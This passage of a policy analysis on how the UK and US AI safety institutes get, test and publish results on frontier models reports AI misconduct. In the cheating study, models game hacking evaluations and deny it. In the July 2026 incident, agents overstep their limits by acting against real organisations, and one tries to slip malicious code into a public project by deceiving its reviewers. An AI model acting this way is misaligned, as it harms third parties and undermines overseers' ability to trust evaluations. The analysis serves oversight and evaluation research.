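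Events make it harder to believe that this had always been the policy. Mythos 5 had also been restricted to selected American organisations after a US review, and AISI still tested it. OpenAI gave AISI access to Astra before the model's release in early September. Perhaps American officials had finished with those two models early enough for AISI to test them, or perhaps they began to apply the policy strictly only in September. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relayed reports that a White House order had prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Such an order is probably the best explanation of the company's silence, though Anthropic did not confirm it.

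The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request. The reversal covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and followed private lobbying by Narayan. Reuters reported it as a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The White House and the companies did not immediately comment. Narayan confirmed the news the next day and credited a recent summit, hosted by King Charles, where ministers had met technology executives. He said he was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but that Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

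The 17 days cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. AISI lost access to Anthropic's models for longer than that. The reversal came 40 days after the release of Mythos 5.1, and a pre-release test would have begun some time before the release. This is a long gap, since at least four new models from the two companies went on sale during it.

A hold "until US review" can also prevent pre-release testing without forbidding it. Suppose a company gives American officials a model 30 days before launch, as the June order envisaged, and AISI needs two weeks for its quick tests. The Americans would have to finish within 16 days to leave AISI enough time. If they took the full 30, AISI would get the model on launch day unless the company agreed to delay the launch, which it might not do in a close race with its rivals.

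### What people made of it

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, thought the Mythos 5.1 decision was only the start. He argued that the US government increasingly treats its country's lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". On this view, the US government sees the foreign institutes' early access as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

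Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, saw it as a loss for safety in general and a "worrying precedent", and said AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, putting the American review first gives the early work to the institute with less capacity. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that governments should make independent testing mandatory, because an institute that depends on developers volunteering "has no teeth". Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, blamed British regulation of online speech, which suggests that AISI's access could be used as leverage in disputes unrelated to AI safety.

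The Next Web proposed a fair test at the time: if AISI got Anthropic's next frontier model before release, the omission would look like an exception. The next launch was on 22 September, and according to Kelly, AISI did not get that model beforehand. The White House then changed its mind, so it is still unclear whether the omission was an exception. On 1 December AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for which it had tested OpenAI's newest model with the hacking safeguards disabled. OpenAI was evidently again giving AISI access that the public cannot get. Whether AISI had the model before its release is unclear from the study's summary.

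### Would a law settle it?

The European Union already has the legal power that AISI lacks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. If a company's documents do not settle whether it is complying, or if a model may pose a serious risk across the EU, the Commission may evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may demand access to the model, including its source code, through the company's programming interface or other technical means. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

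In principle, that would allow a real rerun, because the Commission can ask for documents as well as the model. The main limit is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the power is much better suited to checking a claim after release than before it. A model that a company sells only to selected American organisations may not be on the European market. Fable 5.1 was on general sale and Mythos 5.1 was not, so the Commission might have a clear right to examine Fable but only a doubtful right to examine Mythos, although they are the same underlying model.

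European officials got their access to Anthropic's models through negotiation. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, and it still did not have Mythos 5.1. ENISA is separate from the Commission and lacks its powers over models, so the episode did not test those powers. But it does show that the American restrictions affected the EU as well as the UK.

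Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but Britain has not passed such a law. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that Labour based the promise on AI abilities that were hypothetical at the time but now exist. In July Narayan said legislation might eventually form part of the government's approach. By December the business secretary had rejected mandatory testing.

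Such a law would have to specify whether an institute could test only the base model or, as eWeek pointed out, also an agent with tools, credentials, network access and permission to run programs. AISI's findings about Mythos 5 and Astra concerned agents, and AISI could not have made them with access to the base model alone unless it supplied the rest itself. If the law did not also cover test files and scoring code, reruns would remain as difficult as they are now.

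Such a law might also fail to get a model submitted. If Parliament had required Anthropic to submit Mythos 5.1 while the White House was asking the company to withhold it, I think Anthropic would almost certainly have followed Washington, which could have imposed export controls next. If the British law applied only to models on sale in Britain, Anthropic would not have broken it, because Mythos 5.1 was not on sale there. Legislation would therefore help more when a company is merely reluctant than when its own government has told it to refuse.

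American officials, by contrast, can get models without much trouble, but their access has little formal basis. The June order kept the process voluntary, and the commitments that companies signed in Washington in September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, are voluntary too. The review that officials settled in August applies only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). Excluding open-weight models does little harm to replication, because anyone can test them after release, but it may matter more for safety, since a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. The proposals in Congress to license private verifiers would give CAISI or its parent department a firmer role, but mainly as a supervisor of other testers.

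A disclosure law might do more for replication than a power to seize models. It would require developers to state in each system card which institutes had received the model, which checkpoint they had, with what safeguards, for how many days, and whether they had the developer's test materials. Because the law would not transfer models to anyone, it would be much less likely to conflict with American export controls. It would also close the gap that Rost identified, in which nobody has to tell the public when a lab declines to share a model. In September, someone told a newspaper that AISI had not tested Mythos 5.1, which is how readers found out.

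## Staff, computing budgets and test security

An institute that has received a model still needs staff to test it, computing power to run the tests and equipment that can contain the model's actions. In 2026 a security failure stopped AISI's riskiest hacking tests for about two months, while developers were releasing some of their strongest models.

### What the institutes have to work with

AISI had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and has probably grown since, but a current official headcount is hard to find. Figures for CAISI's staff, budget and computing power are also hard to find. In December 2026 Metreweli, the head of MI6, cited a figure of £80 million for AISI's funding. This may include money from the package in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which ministers presented on 24 October as partly a way to keep the country safe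 from threats.

The number of models tested is better documented. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems, a little over one a month. DSIT, the science ministry, also put the total at more than 30 in its annual report for 2025–26. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but it may not have tested more models than AISI, because one model can go through several evaluations.

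Developers can release models much faster than AISI tested them in 2024, when even its quickest tests took one to two weeks per model. Between 1 and 22 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI launched six models, two of which (Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1) share the same underlying model.

DSIT also lists Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025. It can run open-weight models, but not Claude or GPT, whose developers keep the weights private.

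Some tests depend more on people than on computing power. For chemistry and biology, AISI developed two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, and had experts with PhDs or similar experience answer them for comparison with the models. It also checked some AI-written laboratory instructions in a real lab. Testing safeguards takes experts too, and the work grows as the safeguards improve. AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart.

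Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff AISI's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. They advise AISI to avoid extra jobs such as funding research or leading the use of AI in public services.

### How the token budget changes a score

Computing power affects a test's result as well as its speed. In July 2026, for *More compute, more capability*, AISI gave models increasing token budgets on the same tasks and recorded how their performance changed. One measure was the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes 80% of the time.

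| Token budget per task | What AISI found in its hacking tests |
|---|---|
| 2.5 million | the best models had a time horizon of about 2 hours |
| 10 million or more | models solved a further 8% or so of the short tasks |
| 30 million | the least any model needed to finish The Last Ones |
| 50 million | the best models had a time horizon of about 14 hours |
| 100 million or more | the newest models scored higher still |

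By this measure, a higher token limit can make the same models look seven times as capable, because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI studied its own hacking tasks and a set of software tasks from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and found that tasks that take a person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times the tokens. Tasks that take a person an hour used millions of tokens and week-long tasks would use billions, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

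Extra tokens helped most where a model could check its own work, for instance by running code. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI also found that newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did, so a low limit hides more of a newer model's ability. For models from the past year, time horizons rose about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which shortens the estimated doubling time by more than a third.

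The fictional company's score of 4 out of 40 could result from such a limit. Suppose the company stopped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. An institute that reran the test with the same limit would again see the model solve about four tasks, even if it could solve fifteen with 50 million. Running more short attempts would not make up for the limit. Fifty million tokens is enough for one long attempt or twenty attempts of 2.5 million, but all twenty short attempts will fail if the task needs at least 10 million tokens of continuous work.

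AISI now tests frontier models at several computing budgets. It is also trying to define a minimum informative budget by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model solve harder tasks. If a developer also published its model's scores at several budgets, an institute could see whether the score was still rising at the largest budget it tested.

This kind of testing uses many tokens. At 100 million tokens each, the 62 attempts needed to tell a 30% success rate from a 10% one use 6.2 billion tokens for one model on one range. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, a full evaluation on short tasks consists of five runs on each of 107 tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens per run, or up to 26.75 billion in total.

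AISI can still afford the bill. In July 2026 it compared seven models on two ranges in 122 runs. Making 62 attempts for every pairing of model and range would have taken 868 runs and cost about $74,000, at the $85 that AISI quoted for a full-length attempt with Opus 4.6. Newer models may cost several times as much, but the total would still be small compared with £80 million. AISI does not state in its post on token budgets who pays for the tokens. If developers supply them free, AISI saves money, but a developer could limit the testing by limiting the tokens.

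Staff time is probably the tighter constraint, because someone has to find out what happened in each run. Most of the 6.2 billion tokens would come from the model rereading its own earlier work. Even if only one in a hundred were new text, that would be more than 40 million words.

Some comparisons need far fewer tokens. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* reports that 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens, were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. If that meant 20 runs on each of the 107 tasks, the total would be only about a twelfth of the full evaluation's allowance. An institute could use short runs to check a claim that a new model is better than the last one. They would be much less useful for checking a claim that a model cannot do something, because new models sometimes solve tasks that earlier results gave no reason to expect they could.

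### When the model cheats

A test can run without a fault and still give the wrong score if the model cheats. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, dated 21 July 2026, defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal by going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules. In AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, some models searched the internet for the solution instead of breaking into the target system. Others attacked a computer that was not the target or probed the testing software for the answer.

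Every model in the study sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which AISI attributed to differences in how developers train their models.

AISI's staff read transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did, to catch cheating. An AI monitor first checks each transcript and marks suspicious runs and individual actions. The staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cases they had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. They also review transcripts themselves before publishing a capability result. AISI wrote that, to the best of its knowledge, no model had cheated successfully in its published results. That assurance depends on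 how well the monitor and staff detect cheating, and AISI acknowledged that its methods may become less effective as models improve.

Asking models whether they cheated is unreliable. They often failed to admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Many also never mentioned the cheating in their written reasoning. AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this analysis because it did not have full access to these models' reasoning. OpenAI did not state in its system card for GPT-5.5 whether the institutes could see the model's reasoning.

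In late 2025, CAISI staff used an AI tool to search its old evaluation transcripts for solutions that models had reached by cheating, NIST reported. They found such solutions in at least 0.3% of the transcripts for Cybench and 4.8% of those for CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark. On CVE-Bench, models had crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. These figures count only successful cheating, so they are not comparable with AISI's 14.1%, which counts attempts.

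Even a 4.8% cheating rate can distort a score when the tester counts a task as solved after one success in ten attempts. If cheating were spread evenly over the tasks, the chance of at least one false success per task would be 1 − 0.952^10, or about 39%. A model with no hacking ability would appear to solve 15 or 16 of the fictional company's 40 tasks. In practice cheating probably clusters in the few tasks with loopholes, so the distortion would be smaller, but nobody could tell how much smaller without reading the transcripts.

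A rerun does not solve this problem, because if the company's test has a loophole, the model can use it again and the two inflated scores will match. Transcripts also reveal errors that make a model look weaker than it is. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts and found refusals and faults in the use of tools, among other problems. An institute that compared only the final scores could easily blame a developer for a mistake in the institute's own set-up.

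### The July 2026 incident

One case in the cheating study suggests that more serious incidents could happen. AISI had accidentally made a hacking task impossible, and a model trying to solve it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. The attempt failed and set off a security alert.

A week after AISI published that study, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving another hacking test. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in the test had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July. Staff discovered this on 28 July, and within about an hour they stopped all the runs and isolated the machines.

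Most of the unauthorised acts came from one sustained effort by an agent using Mythos 5. It tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the people who could approve it. A human reviewer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that several attempts had come close to succeeding.

Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) included unauthorised acts, against one of 35 (3%) with GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautioned that it had seen only a few events under very specific conditions. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. The usual formulas for success rates and margins of error assume that one attempt cannot affect the next.

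AISI's own choices contributed. It had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, as a real attacker would, and switched off the developers' hacking safeguards to measure the models' full ability. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going out of bounds. But some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. Nobody had told them not to use the internet in this way, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests live. AISI admitted it had been too slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as models improved.

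Private testers had similar trouble. OpenAI reported that Irregular, the security firm that had also tested GPT-5.5, meant to run a set of hacking tests offline, but a configuration error gave the models internet access. AISI said it would work with METR, an outside evaluator, on an independent review of its own incident.

### What the pause meant for new models

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident and made three changes before resuming them. It tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reconsidered the design of its tests and the environments that contain them. In its August report, it had also promised extra checks that every task could be solved by the intended route. Several AISI teams did this work, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for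 evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused outside hacking evaluations of its unreleased models after three incidents it disclosed in July. Kobie's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (2026) reports that the company was testing again under new rules by 1 September. Mythos 5.1 went on sale that day. American pressure is still the most likely reason that AISI did not test the model, but the pause may have left less time for any outsider to do so.

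All six of the September models therefore came out while AISI's riskiest tests were on hold. Even with full access to Mythos 5.1, AISI could not have repeated the range tests it had run on Mythos Preview under the old conditions. The White House also requested that new models be withheld, so for the last week of September AISI was short of both models and permission from its own security staff to run some of the most important tests.

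Some testing continued during the pause. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for sabotage before its release, and used simulations to test it for attacks on outside software projects without putting real people at risk. Such simulations are probably better for testing a model's behaviour than its hacking ability, since a simulated computer may not respond as a real one would.

On 1 December, 89 days after GPT-6 Astra's release, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on a new hacking range called Zero Energy. Its designers did not plant a way in, and they put the network through a security review, so a model has to find a weakness for itself. Both Astra models solved it. This removes one objection to AISI's earlier ranges, in which the designers had guaranteed that a route existed. But the results came too late for anyone who wanted to weigh OpenAI's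 claims at launch.

The new controls may also make AISI's older scores harder to compare with new ones. A model with restricted internet access may do worse on the same range than one that could download any tool. Unless AISI reruns some older models under the new controls, readers could mistake a change in the test for a change in the models' abilities.

### Whether two institutes would get the same answer

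AISI and CAISI belong to an international network with members in Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's joint exercises are the most obvious place to look for evidence that government testers agree with one another.

In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, AISI led the hacking tests, and Singapore's institute led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The participants ran open-weight and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks. Singapore's part covered nine languages and examined how well AI models can judge an agent's behaviour. Institutes that use different AI judges could score the same transcript differently.

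The organisers were more interested in how to run such tests than in the scores, so the exercise did not produce a rate of agreement. They had good reason to focus on method, because earlier rounds had shown that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". As a small example, the two published ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 differ by nearly three times CAISI's stated margin of error.

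A cleaner experiment would be fairly cheap. Several institutes could run the same task files on the same open-weight model, with fixed prompts and a fixed token budget, without seeing one another's results. Any large difference would have to come from the equipment or from mistakes, since chance alone would produce only small ones. They could then repeat the test with each institute choosing its own prompts, and the additional spread would show how much the results depend on the testers' skill. Without such a figure, an institute whose result differs from a developer's cannot say how much two honest testers' results would normally differ. The network completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, and this experiment would also show whether following it brings institutes' scores closer together.

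### Tools that make reruns cheaper

Much of the work in rerunning a test is rebuilding it. Inspect, which AISI released as free software in April 2024, reduces this work by giving testers a common way to write prompts, connect a model to tools and score its answers. In November 2024 AISI added a public collection of dozens of ready-made tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use Inspect, including some in the United States.

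Inspect can also contain the programs a model runs by putting them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, as AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes. A sandbox protects outsiders only if the tester also restricts its connection to the internet. In July the agents reached the internet without breaking out of AISI's sandbox, because AISI had left that connection open.

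In 2026 AISI released optstop, a free tool that decides how many attempts each task needs. It keeps running tasks whose results are uncertain and stops when an estimate is precise or stable enough. This can save many attempts because tasks differ so much in how many they need. By the Wilson formula, a tester needs about 93 attempts to measure a success rate of 50% to within ten percentage points, but only about 25 for a rate of 5%. If a model almost always fails 30 of the company's 40 tasks, most of the computing budget can go to the other ten. The published method has to include the stopping rule, because a tester who could stop at any time could wait for the score they wanted.

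These tools would help most if developers used them too. OpenAI could still decide whether to share its 15 cyber-range scenarios, but if it supplied them as Inspect files, with the token budget and scoring code, an institute could rerun them without first rebuilding 15 networks.

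## What the agreements allow the institutes to publish

An institute that cannot publish its findings cannot inform outsiders, even if it has the right model, enough staff and the developer's own test files. Both governments have released documents about their arrangements with AI companies, but these contain very little about publication.

### What the published texts cover

Britain has signed a general memorandum of understanding with each of three AI companies. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is mostly about using AI in public services and supporting British science and startups. Its one sentence on AISI commits the two sides only to continue their research on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), signed five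 months later, is even looser, listing a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI as something the partnership "may" include.

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) runs for 36 months and promises AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models, but does not define "priority". Its only rules on handling information concern privacy and personal data.

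None of the three documents covers who may publish a test result, or when. All are voluntary and not legally binding, and they are "without prejudice" to binding agreements, so they do not affect other contracts. Companies seldom hand over an unreleased product without a confidentiality contract, so AISI probably has one with each developer, but the texts do not appear to be public.

Google DeepMind also signed a separate research memorandum with AISI in December 2025. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) lists "joint reports and publications" as part of the memorandum. The planned research covers ways of monitoring a model's reasoning, the emotional effects of AI on its users, and its effects on the economy. The commitment to publish jointly does not cover the results of testing a new model. Joint reports would be poorly suited to those results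 anyway, because both sides have to agree on the text.

In the United States, NIST has described the purposes of CAISI's agreements with five developers and said that officials drafted them to be flexible enough to respond quickly to advances in AI. It did not publish the terms, and its announcement contains no commitment to publish results.

The public does not know whether the company sees a draft of the institute's report and for how long, whether it can strike out findings or only correct factual errors, or who decides if the two sides disagree. AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks conflicted with OpenAI's claims at launch, so OpenAI either had no right to block it or chose not to. The difference matters because a company with a veto can influence what an institute's staff write even if it has never used that veto.

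### What a freedom-of-information request could obtain

In Britain, anyone can ask a government department for documents under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Suppose a journalist asks for AISI's contract with the fictional company and for its scores on the 40 hacking tasks. Officials would look first at section 41, which exempts information that the department obtained from somebody else in confidence, if that person could sue over its release. The exemption is absolute, so officials do not have to weigh the public interest, as the Act usually requires, although a court would consider it in deciding whether anyone could sue.

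Section 41 would protect the company's test files and the technical details of its model. It is a weaker ground for withholding AISI's scores, because AISI produced them itself. The Information Commissioner, who enforces the Act, generally considers it a weaker ground for withholding contract terms too, because both parties negotiated them.

The department would then probably turn to section 43, which covers trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests. Here officials do have to weigh the public interest, and the journalist could reasonably argue that people should know how accurate a widely used product's safety claims are.

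National security would be a much bigger obstacle. One exemption covers information that officials need to withhold to protect national security, and another gives absolute protection to information from or about the intelligence agencies. The National Cyber Security Centre, which works closely with AISI, is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. A request for hacking test results could easily fail on these grounds even if the company did not object to their release.

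The American Freedom of Information Act works similarly. Its fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained "from a person", which includes a company but not the government itself. Since the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, companies no longer have to show that disclosure would cause them serious competitive harm. The exemption applies if the owner normally keeps the information private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A system prompt or a set of unpublished test questions would easily meet that standard.

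CAISI's own measurements are harder to classify, and their status depends largely on the legal form of its agreements. Federal laboratories often work with companies under cooperative research and development agreements. The law governing these agreements requires the laboratory to protect the company's confidential information. It also lets the laboratory withhold results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential had the company supplied them. NIST did not specify in its announcement whether CAISI's agreements take this form. If they do, CAISI could lawfully withhold its scores for a model until long after the company had stopped selling it.

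Classified results have an exemption of their own, and CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified environments.

These laws determine what a government must hand over on request. They do not prevent an institute from voluntarily publishing its own scores. A confidentiality contract can prevent that, as can a United States criminal law against officials who disclose trade secrets without authority. The wording of the contracts therefore matters more to replication than the exemptions do, but the public cannot read the contracts.

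### How a finding reaches the public

Without the contracts, the best evidence is what the institutes and companies have actually published. Findings have come out in four ways.

| Route | Example | Who chooses the words | Can readers match it to a claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the institute's own report | AISI on Claude Mythos Preview | the institute, within its contract | usually |
| a passage in a system card | CAISI's tests of GPT-5.5 | the developer | sometimes |
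| combined figures | AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* | the institute | no |
| private feedback | weaknesses fixed before release | nobody, unless a party discloses it later | no |

An institute's own report is the best of these for checking a claim, because readers get the method and the score directly from the testers. Its main weakness is delay. For example, AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra came out 25 days after the model's launch.

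System cards are quicker, but the developer decides what goes in. In a survey of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, OpenAI said it had worked with the British and American institutes to add a layer of validation for key risks. It reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", and it decides when that is the case.

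This discretion can do harm even when no one lies. Suppose AISI tests the fictional company's model on the same 40 hacking tasks with better prompts, and the model solves nine instead of four. The company writes in its system card that "government testing was broadly consistent with our own assessment". That is defensible, since a model that solves nine hard tasks may still be of little help to an attacker. But readers won't learn that the score more than doubled unless AISI publishes its result. CAISI's part of the GPT-5.5 card similarly described the results without giving any scores.

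Combined figures allow an institute to publish something about tests it might otherwise have to keep entirely confidential. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, describes a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to jailbreak two models but doesn't name them. That figure is useful to a minister who wants to know whether safeguards are improving, but not to a customer who wants to know whether a particular company's safeguards work. A company with poor safeguards may also benefit from the good impression the figure creates.

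Private feedback is the hardest to study. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes one case that became public in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI each reported that AISI and CAISI had helped to evaluate and strengthen their safeguards. AISI said the work was meant to improve governments' understanding of the risks and help leading developers make their systems more secure. The companies described weaknesses they had already dealt with, which are the findings companies are most willing to discuss. For most other private feedback, the public has only the science department's count of "dozens" of vulnerabilities.

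Politicians also occasionally make an institute's work public. In November, the prime minister read MPs part of AISI's letter, but he chose the extract.

### How many results come out

By about 5 May 2026, when CAISI reported its total of more than 40 evaluations, the centre and its predecessor had published at least five reports on particular developers' models. Two of these, written with AISI in late 2024, covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. This is about one report for every eight evaluations, but the ratio is crude because a single report can draw on several evaluations and some results appeared in system cards instead.

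CAISI's three most recent reports are all about companies that have no agreement with it, so no contract could stop it from publishing unfavourable results. During the same period, readers learned about CAISI's tests of American models mostly from the developers, or from the comparison columns in its reports on Chinese models. CAISI's mandate to assess foreign models partly explains why it has been most open about developers it has no working relationship with. Since then, according to the Associated Press, it has stopped publishing its research.

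AISI has published more about American models, including several unfavourable results. But it had tested more than 30 systems by December 2025 and reported much of what it learned only as trends.

Publishing a small share of results misleads readers only if a result affects its own chance of publication. Suppose an institute has tested 40 models, and its results supported the developer's claim in 30 cases and contradicted it in ten. Companies raise few objections to favorable results, so the institute publishes 40% of the supportive results but only 10% of the contradictory ones. Readers see 12 supportive results and one contradictory result, and conclude that developers' claims hold up 92% of the time, when the true figure is 75%.

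In general, if *a* is the true share of supportive results, *p* is the chance that the institute publishes a supportive result, and *q* is the chance that it publishes a contradictory one, then the supportive share that readers see is

*ap* ÷ (*ap* + (1 − *a*)*q*).

When *p* and *q* are equal, this equals *a*, however few results are published. Readers who knew *p* and *q* could also correct for the bias by dividing the 12 by 0.4 and the 1 by 0.1 to recover the original 30 and 10, but nobody outside the institutes knows these rates.

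When an institute publishes nothing about a new model, a reader also has slightly more reason to doubt the developer's system card, though this is far from proof that anything is wrong. In the example, nine of the institute's 27 unpublished results (33%) contradict the developer, compared with 25% of all its results.

The bias could also favor results that contradict developers, because staff have limited time to write reports and may prefer to spend it on striking findings. If the institute published eight of its ten contradictory results and three of its thirty supportive ones, readers would think that developers were wrong 73% of the time. AISI's most prominent reports of autumn 2026 were about misbehaving models, which could reflect this preference or simply how the models behaved.

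Medicine had a similar problem with drug trials, and medical journals and legislators responded by requiring researchers to register trials at or near the start. An institute could do the same by listing every model it tests, with the date and type of test, whether or not it later publishes a result. It would have to withhold the names of unreleased models to protect the companies' plans, but it could publish how many it had withheld. Readers would then know the total number tested, which would be a large improvement on "more than 40".

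### How much of a system card outsiders can verify

Many findings reach the public only through system cards, so it matters how far outsiders can check what the cards say. The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, examined this question in the summer of 2026. CAISS is unrelated to the American centre now called CAISSI. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises the results of comparing that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers did not test any models, so this report calls their work a review.

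The main finding was that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in Anthropic's card. Some depended on the company's internal testing software or its own unpublished evaluation methods. Others needed a very large computing budget or a model configuration that Anthropic did not offer to customers. At the time, no outsider could have tried, because Anthropic had shut down both models worldwide to comply with the American export-control directive.

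CAISS found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. Anthropic disclosed more than its rivals about how its model compared with competitors' models and whether test questions had leaked into the training data, but it no longer disclosed some details that its earlier cards had included about such leaks.

AISI tested Mythos 5 before its release and found it about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic published this finding in the model's card, but CAISS thought the card reported it, along with weaker defences against hidden instructions and poorer handling of self-harm, "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The researchers called this the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model more favourably than the evidence justified. They saw comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

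How prominently a developer should report a finding is partly a matter of taste, and a careful reader of the card could find the sevenfold figure. But few journalists or customers read a long technical document to the end, so a developer that writes the summary decides what most people will remember. If AISI had published the same figure on its own website that day, the headline would have been different.

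CAISS also noticed that Anthropic had added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without telling the user. If an institute without special access tested the public version of such a model and got a lower score than the company's, it could not tell whether the company had exaggerated or the safeguard had lowered the score. It might even underestimate how dangerous the model was. A developer can have good reasons for not announcing a safeguard to attackers, but a tester needs to know about it.

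### What embedded assessors may publish

Companies have disclosed more about the terms they offer private evaluators than governments have about their own agreements, so the private terms can show how a right to publish works in practice.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving six people from METR staff-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot share everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see that information and share their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to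 Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

Redactions can remove a great deal even where there is no veto. METR published an assessment on 5 November, after its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed company staff about fifteen times and examined internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers can see METR's conclusion and its margin of error (1.5 to 2.8 times for the main benchmark measure), but they cannot examine most of the evidence themselves, so they have to trust METR much as they would otherwise have to trust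 the company.

Even so, the arrangement produced a better check on a public statement than most outsiders could have managed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, which METR could read, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the overall figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate but gave the wrong impression, which nobody could have shown without the private figures.

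METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, using a version with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one. METR tried to mark each place where evidence unavailable to readers had influenced its conclusions. An institute could easily do the same without burdening the developer.

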